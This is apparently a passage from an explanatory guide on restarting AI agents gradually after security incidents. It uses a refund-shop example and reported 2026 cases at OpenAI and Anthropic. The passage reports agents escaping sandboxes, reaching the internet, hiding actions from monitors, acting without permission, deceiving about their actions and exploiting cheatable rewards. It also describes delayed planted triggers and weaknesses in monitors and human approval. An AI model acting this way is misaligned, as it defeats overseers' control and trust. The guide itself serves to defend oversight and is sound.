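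| 4. Refunds to $20 | The same, and refunds | One per order, to the card that paid; $20 per account a month; $200 a day | 300 reviewed refunds without a violation | A request that breaks the one-refund rule: stage 3. A claim of standing approval: stage 1 |
| 5. Refunds to $200 | The same | One per order, to the card that paid; $200 per account a month; $1,500 a day | Close monitoring ends after 300 refunds, a full month and one run of every scheduled job | The same as in stage 4 |

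The account limit in stage 4 is easy to overlook. If the shop lowered only the limit per refund, a thief with enough orders could still collect ten refunds of $20 under the existing cap of $200 per account.

Stages 2 and 3 take five days each and stage 4 takes 30, so the agent can't pay a $200 refund until 40 days after the replays. Until then, staff review its work and do the tasks it can't yet do. This takes 65 hours, at one minute per letter, three per refund paid by hand and two per refund reviewed, and costs $1,950 at $30 an hour.

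That is a lot for a shop that lost $2,660, especially since the new caps would limit the loss from a repeat by one account to $190. The full plan is hard to justify on financial grounds alone unless the thief has many accounts. A shop that can't spare the time could use 100 actions per stage, which cuts the cost to about $650 but raises the bound on the violation rate from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. It could also skip the last stage and keep the $75 limit permanently, with a person paying larger refunds.

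Each stage also needs instructions that match its tools. An agent that is still told to resolve every complaint but has lost the refund tool has an impossible task, and may look for another way to satisfy the customer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, because agents given impossible tasks often look for workarounds. In stage 2, the refund agent's instructions should therefore be to propose the refund and count the letter as done.

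Anthropic also asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. In its July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. The shop should write "do not send this letter" instead of "you cannot send letters", in case the permissions are wrong.

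### What 300 clean actions can support

The figure of 300 comes from the 3/*n* bound, which puts the violation rate below about 1 per cent if reviewers miss nothing and later actions resemble the reviewed ones. With the $20 limit, the agent pays 300 refunds a month, so a 1 per cent rate would produce three bad refunds, costing at most $60. With the $200 limit, it pays 900 a month, and the same rate would produce nine bad refunds, costing up to $1,800.

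To keep the possible loss at $60 a month, the shop would need a bound of one in 3,000, which requires 9,000 clean refunds. At ten a day, stage 4 would last nearly two and a half years. The shop therefore relies mostly on the payment provider's limits for the last promotion, since the 300 refunds only show that nothing is badly wrong.

Actions that an agent completes without a problem at different stages shouldn't be added together as one larger sample. If a shop's agent handles 300 drafts, 300 replies and 300 small refunds without a problem, the shop has a sample of only 300 refunds, all of them small.

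Repeating a failed count until it succeeds weakens the test. An agent with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a count of 300 actions, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. After a violation, the shop should start a new count only when somebody has explained the failure and changed something. But an agent that breaks a rule once in a thousand actions, which the shop might accept, fails a count of 300 about a quarter of the time and has only a 30 per cent chance of passing four in a row. The shop therefore has to decide in advance which errors are violations, such as disclosing another customer's address, and which are not, such as a clumsy sentence, or it will be tempted to excuse real violations after a few frustrating restarts.

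Attempts that another system refused also count as violations. After the 20 September incident, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI found further cases of agents reaching external services. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers had sometimes concluded that it had not got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. A shop that counts only completed bad refunds could make a similar mistake and move an agent to the next stage even though it tries to pay the thief every day.

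### Going back

Moving the agent up a stage should require evidence and a person's decision, but a single trigger should be enough to move it back down, even before anyone has worked out what the trigger means. OpenAI's failed automatic stop in September led to confusion about whether anyone should stop the run at all, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the trigger is written down beforehand, staff don't have to settle that question during a run.

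OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a job's progress within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it generates output, so the stop doesn't depend on the job obeying a command. A person or an automated system still has to give the instruction. For the refund agent, the shop can save each stage's limits as a setting at the payment provider and the mail server. Even a tired employee working at night can then return to an earlier stage by selecting its setting.

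How far back the agent goes depends on the violation. One stage is enough if the previous stage's limits would have made the same act harmless. If the agent repeats the pattern of the original incident, it goes back to isolated replay, because the shop's explanation of the cause is probably wrong or incomplete. Going back only one stage would still let the agent write to customers.

### OpenAI's return of August 2026

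After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored code execution through a more limited and secure path. It then judged each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

OpenAI returned code execution first, although it is among the most powerful abilities an agent can have. OpenAI doesn't explain the choice, but much of its research presumably can't run without code execution, and the restored version had access to less than the old one.

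OpenAI also staged the return by model and by scale. It applied its strictest requirements to Astra and to all cyber work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it carried out and evaluated smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. An operator with many copies of one agent can also stage the return by scale, for example by restarting five copies before restarting five thousand.

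A review of each workload can find only the problems that reviewers know to look for, and it did not prevent the September incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* recounts that OpenAI had kept some network connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Each connection had a legitimate purpose, and nobody would have thought of a logging service as one of the agent's tools.

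### The restart of 1 October 2026

During the September pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The teams found flaws in almost every remaining service, and Business Standard reports that these flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

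This is a much harder test than replaying the incident because the attackers look for new routes, but it can still miss some. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. OpenAI also designed and graded the test itself. The main source for the results is OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, which uses them as illustrations.

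Reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but without live internet access. The models instead work with indexed and stored web content, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, so they can still practise searching and browsing. This removes the outward channel from the dangerous combination and keeps most of the useful ability.

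Mediafax reports that OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident and planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. Starting again takes a lot of computing, but it avoids having to prove that a model that learned to look for ways out no longer does so. OpenAI also added two independent blocks, each of which should prevent the same access on its own.

OpenAI intends to keep internet access off until it considers its safeguards adequate. This stage has a fixed set of tools and a limit, but the published accounts give no measurable test for ending it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before the restart, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It describes full safety cases as something to build towards. An outsider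 therefore can't tell how much evidence OpenAI would want before reconnecting a model.

Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs, although the company told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. One flaw the two groups had found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

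### What Anthropic resumed and what it kept paused

Anthropic sorted its work by risk after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. Its post of 31 August gives the position about a month later:

| Work | Position on 31 August | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Resumed after a brief pause | A monitor that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs; stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
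| External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed | Evaluators follow new practices, such as no internet access by default and a check of the sandbox before each evaluation |
| Most reinforcement learning | Resumed; the higher-risk part had paused for several weeks | A similar monitor in the higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk training environments | Paused | A person has to review each one |
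| Other high-risk training environments | Paused | They need an updated monitor |

Anthropic gave the paused environments different conditions for resuming, so those that needed only a manual review didn't have to wait for new software. The company doesn't say how many stayed paused or what a reviewer had to find before releasing one.

An earlier pause at Anthropic shows how such a release can go wrong. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.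 The refund shop could require a written reason whenever somebody overrules a trigger, and have a second person read it.

Anthropic has since withdrawn some access again, saying in November that it had temporarily suspended at least some of the tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Steps back like this are part of a staged return, and if an operator treats them as a scandal, staff will stop reporting triggers.

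### A trigger that comes late

Suppose a second planted instruction survived the clean-up and takes effect only when a customer mentions a particular discontinued product, which happens in one letter in 5,000. Stage 2 covers 300 letters and has a 6 per cent chance of including such a letter. Over all 40 days of the live stages before the $200 limit, the chance is about 38 per cent. The agent will therefore probably earn every promotion with the instruction still in place.

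Stages can't rule out such a trigger, and they may lead the shop to blame the wrong tool when the trigger appears. If the letter arrives in stage 5, the shop will suspect the higher refund limit, even though the instruction has been there since March. The stages do keep the loss small if the letter arrives early.

Matsuoka lists other possible triggers, including dates, events that build up over several turns of a conversation, and a particular set of tools or permissions. If the trigger is a set of permissions, the promotion itself sets off the harm. Before each promotion, the shop should replay the agent in isolation with the next stage's full list of tools, and with the clock moved to the end of the month and the end of the year. For triggers that nobody thought to test, the shop depends on having cleaned the memory properly and on caps that never expire.

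### Harm that needs two tools

If a misled agent needs both the order lookup and the mail tool to leak an address, the leak can't happen in stage 2 and may well show up in stage 3. Stages work best in this case. But the shop may blame the mail tool and spend a week repairing it, when the problem is the combination of the two tools.

The shop can settle the question by replaying the failed case 100 times with only the lookup, 100 times with only the mail tool and 100 times with both. If the address leaks in none of the first 200 runs and in 12 of the last 100, neither tool alone is enough to cause the leak, and restricting either should stop it. The shop can then choose the restriction that interferes less with the agent's work, which is probably restricting the lookup, since the agent rarely needs someone else's order to answer a customer.

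The test assumes that both tools belong to the same agent. If the refund agent proposes a note, a careless employee accepts it, and the disputes agent acts on it a week later, nothing unusual appears in the refund agent's stages. An operator should pause promotions for every agent that shares the store until someone finds the source.

### An agent that behaves well until it has power

The shop learns very little from the agent passing the early stages if it behaves well only because it can't yet do much. Even an agent that isn't scheming may have a tendency to overstep that never comes up while the largest possible refund is $20.

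A clean record can even slightly raise the suspicion that an agent is of this kind. Suppose the shop sees a 5 per cent chance that its agent is, and assumes that such an agent would make no slips until it had power. That agent would pass a count of 300 actions every time, while a sound agent that slips once in a thousand actions would pass 74 per cent of the time. After one pass, the chance that the agent is of the dangerous kind rises to 6.6 per cent. The count is still useful for finding a failed fix, but not for finding an agent of this kind.

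The shop can offer the agent the power in a simulation and watch what it does. Anthropic has some evidence that this can work. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated cyber tests, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. So a simulation can bring out a dangerous tendency, at least in a model that nobody has trained to hide it.

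However, simulations did not give that warning before the summer's incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope.

Smaller steps don't help much with this kind of agent, because it may wait until the last one to misbehave. The operator should set the final limit at an amount it could afford to lose if it has misjudged the agent. For the refund agent, $1,500 a day with an alert at the cap may be tolerable. If no such limit exists, as with an agent that controls all of a company's backups, the last promotion isn't justified, however many stages the agent has completed without incident.

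### When waiting is dangerous

Withholding an agent's tools can sometimes do more harm than the agent might do with them. Suppose a power company has contained an agent that reroutes electricity around damaged lines, and a storm cuts off a town while the agent is still in its drafting stage. Engineers can reroute the power by hand, but this takes four hours longer, and each extra hour costs $5,000. A wrong switch would cost $400,000.

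The delay costs $20,000, so using the agent is cheaper on average if the chance of a wrong switch is below 5 per cent. If the company runs this operation in a simulator, 59 runs without a wrong switch would put the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on that chance just under 5 per cent. The simulations can run in parallel, so this might take minutes. The company can therefore skip most of the stages and still have some evidence, if the simulator matches the damaged network. If a wrong switch or the four hours without power could kill somebody, comparing dollar costs is no longer enough to decide whether to use the agent.

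The company should return only the tool needed to end the outage, only for the affected lines, and only for a few hours. An engineer should check each switching operation before the agent carries it out. The written plan should set these conditions before an outage, because people working through a storm will otherwise restore every tool. Engineers also need regular practice at rerouting by hand so that the company can still choose to leave the agent off.

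An outage may also be part of an attack. Someone who knows the company relaxes its limits in an emergency has a reason to cause one, so the responders should check whether the outage and the original incident could have the same source. When the power is back, the agent returns to the drafting stage. The switches it made during the storm don't count towards promotion, because an engineer checked each one and might have prevented the mistakes the stage is supposed to reveal.

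## Human approval and the decision to restart

During the power company's storm, an engineer approves each switching operation before the agent carries it out. Someone had to decide earlier that the agent could restart, and someone will decide later whether it has performed well enough to move to the next stage. These three kinds of decision need different people and different evidence.

| Approval | Who gives it in the shop | On what evidence | What the approver must see |
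|---|---|---|---|
| Of a single action | An employee who knows the work and has time to refuse | Records that the agent didn't write | The exact recipient and amount, the order, and what the account has already received |
| Of the next stage | The support manager | The current stage's results, compared with the test written beforehand | Every rejected, corrected or refused request, and every open alert |
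| Of the restart | The owner, after someone who took no part in the repair has challenged it | The cause, the repairs and the tests of each | The full timeline, including facts that don't fit the explanation, and a list of what nobody could check |

In a small organization, one person may have to fill two of these roles. But whoever led the repair shouldn't be the only person to approve the restart, because they would be judging their own work.

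### What the approver has to see

If the approval form reads "Refund for damaged lamp, customer verified", the employee is approving the agent's description of a payment. A better form takes its figures from the payment ledger and the order database:

> $190 to the account ending 4411, for order 5203. This account has already received 13 refunds this month, $2,470 in all.

The running total matters most here, because each of the 14 false refunds looked ordinary by itself.

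Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In its newer auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides which actions may go ahead. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. The omitted text could let an agent steer the classifier into a bad decision. Including it also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised.

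When the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier wrongly treated the request as permission to overwrite the recorded history.

### How quickly attention fades

Human approval is most useful in the first weeks after a restart, when the chance that the fix has failed is still fairly high. A rejected refund is easy to reverse, and each rejection helps the shop find something its replays missed. But reviewers read less carefully as they receive more requests.

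Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

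Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A shopkeeper paying out real money would probably read more carefully. The decline over a session may also be partly due to testers who reached 50 prompts having clicked faster from the start. Still, a reviewer who caught five times as many dangerous requests as these testers would miss about a third of them.

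Users also avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The shop should therefore enforce approval at the payment provider, where a busy employee can't switch it off.

Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, though some of the difference must come from users rejecting safe plans that weren't what they wanted. The gap is modest evidence for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions.

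If the shop's agent makes 400 requests a day and an employee spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 100 minutes a day. The employee finishes the 50th request after twelve and a half minutes. If only the 30 refunds need approval, the same 100 minutes allow more than three minutes for each, which is enough to read the letter and check the order.

### When two checks miss the same things

The shop's monitor may catch some of the bad actions a tired employee misses, but how many depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the agent attempts 100 bad actions, of which the employee would miss 30 and the monitor 20. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses a fifth of the employee's 30, so 6 actions get past both. If the employee also misses every action the monitor misses, 20 get past both, the same number as with the monitor alone.

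In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that human testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The totals imply that both caught 137 and neither caught 110, or 10.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If their errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. The difference is small because the testers missed most of the commands anyway. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11 per cent to 10.4.

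If both checks rely on the same misleading text, that would explain the overlap. The employee and the monitor should therefore work from different evidence. The monitor can read the session while the employee looks at the ledger, the order and the customer's letter. The employee should also decide before seeing the monitor's verdict, because "no problem found" could lead them to stop looking.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it doesn't claim that its classifier can take over every approval. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 8 to 30 per cent.

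### Ending the approval period

Approval periods tend to end because everyone is tired of them. For refunds of up to $20, the shop could instead require all of the following:

- Employees have decided on 300 proposed refunds, which the ten days of stages 2 and 3 supply.
- They have rejected none of them for breaking a rule, and have written down the reason for every other rejection.
- No alert is unresolved, and a second person has read the reasons for dismissing the false ones.
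- Employees have caught at least 18 of 20 bad proposals that the manager planted in the queue.
- The manager has signed and dated a record of what the agent may now do without asking.

The planted proposals are the least familiar item on the list, but without them the others mean little. After 300 clean approvals, the usual bound on the rate of bad refunds is 1 per cent if reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only 70 per cent of bad refunds, the bound rises to 1.4 per cent. With the catch rate of Anthropic's testers it is about 7 per cent, and with their rate after 50 prompts it is 20 per cent. A long run of approvals can therefore come from a sound agent or from an inattentive employee, and the planted cases help to tell which. (The payment provider must recognise them and refuse to pay, whatever the employee decides.)

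The signature matters because it gives one person a reason to check the list and the authority to extend the period if something is missing. The decision should still be reversible. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The shop could similarly bring back approval for every refund if the payment provider refuses three requests in a row.

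Some approval requirements should be permanent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual approval when Claude Code reviews code on his behalf, because that work affects other teams. The shop might keep requiring approval for refunds above $200 and for notes that other agents will read.

### A written case for the restart

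The person who approves a restart needs an argument that the whole system is safe enough, because there is no single action, such as a payment, to inspect. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

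A safety case for the refund agent could fit on a page. One part might read:

A hostile email can't cost the shop more than $200 per account in a month, because the payment provider refuses anything above that, whatever the agent requests. On 20 March an employee tried to exceed the limit in four ways, and the provider refused each one. The claim assumes that the agent has never held the login that changes the limit. If the claim is wrong, the owner switches off refunds at the provider and phones the bank.

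A safety case can easily omit what should happen after a breach is detected. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, compares OpenAI's safety case for the training run of 20 September with what happened. The published summary covers keeping the model off the internet and detecting a breach, but not what should happen after detection, which is the stage at which the automatic stop failed. The assumption about detection was also weaker than it looked, because the settings of a separate traffic detector excluded the environment used for the run. An approver should therefore ask for a list of the systems that each assumption covers.

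In its September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI asks for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express adds in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that agents' transcripts should be stored where nobody can alter them. OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or release. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

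The proposal also includes approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and dissents from staff who imagine in advance that the run has gone wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers this far better than current practice. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power to refuse doesn't sit at one level of management, and would count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts that meeting every item would be a sufficient safety case for a much more capable system.

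### Who may authorise a restart

The team that runs an agent knows it best and can restart it soonest. But that team also has the strongest reason to want it back, and it may lack facts that other teams have. The leaders who handled OpenAI's outage in July lacked such facts. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on escalation and on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but its public account doesn't name the people or roles. The three senior approvers in the September proposal are a partial answer, and only for one kind of training.

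An internal group outside the team can be more detached, if it has the power to refuse. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release, and that the advisory group "may" review the decisions. In both accounts, the advisory group is the closest thing to an independent internal reviewer, but it only gives advice, and managers responsible for the company's progress decide.

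Recent changes at OpenAI have not made internal independence look stronger. In July the company dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In early October it dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI says they violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that staff may now speak less openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees think dissent is risky, few will offer it, even when a procedure calls for it.

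OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and acted without asking permission. This is evidence in favour of internal review, since it shows that OpenAI can reject its own model. But OpenAI had released the predecessor less than a month before, so cancelling was easier than it would be for a company with nothing else to sell.

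Critics want people outside the lab to make the decision, or at least to see the evidence for it. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in October. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argues that learning by trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that labs should use layered safeguards like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. Zinner objects more narrowly that after a containment failure, the lab that lost control decides when to try again, and that nobody has settled whether outside auditors get to see the evidence beforehand.

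Zinner quotes an opposing view from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang says a company finds the cause, fixes it and improves its process, and "it's as simple as engineering". He also welcomes outside auditors and wants labs to spend far more on verification. Zinner replies that OpenAI's training already penalised the behaviour seen in September, and the model did it anyway. If the obvious repair was in place before the failure, the company's confidence that its next repair will work is weaker evidence than Huang suggests.

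In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, partly to meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord of September. As described, they will assess and report, not authorise a restart. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what someone approving a restart would most want to know.

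#### Speed

Waiting for an outside review could make a pause much longer. Apollo's assessment is to last four months, about eleven times as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. A company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI cites the drawbacks of its pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under its proposal, every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing an agreed level of capability. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

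The competitive disadvantage is a better reason to impose the same condition on every lab than to drop it. The review can also be limited to the repair. A pilot by METR and Redwood Research, with one researcher from each, took about three weeks, and checking a single repair should take less time. Only the restart needs to wait for approval, because whoever is on call must be free to stop an agent immediately.

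#### Expertise

Outside investigators may barely have time to learn systems that insiders already know. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It would be unreasonable to expect outsiders with so little time to certify that an entire research system is safe.

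Outside reviewers can still find reasons to refuse a restart, which is often easier than confirming that it is safe. In their pilot, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions, CNA reported. It would be sensible for insiders to write the safety case and outsiders to look for flaws in it, with no restart while a serious finding is unresolved. The outsiders would also have to test the repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done when they reported.

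#### Confidentiality

AI companies worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals. In the pilot, the researchers used only OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive details. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

Apollo's terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the resulting gaps affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

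The bigger dispute is over the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that they can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

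Confidentiality is a good reason to limit what an assessor publishes, but a much weaker reason to limit what an assessor sees. In July, a team that wasn't running the response knew the most important facts, and an outsider would look for facts like those in internal messages. A body that authorises restarts could publish only its decision, the questions it couldn't answer and the conditions it set.

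In ordinary business, outsiders already have this kind of authority whenever they control something the agent needs. Salesforce decided when to reconnect Salesloft's products, after an outside firm had checked the repairs. The refund shop's payment provider could likewise refuse to issue a new key until it has seen the limits working. No outsider has this control over OpenAI's training runs, because the company controls both the models and the research systems they run in. An outside body would need a contract or a law to give it the power to block a restart.
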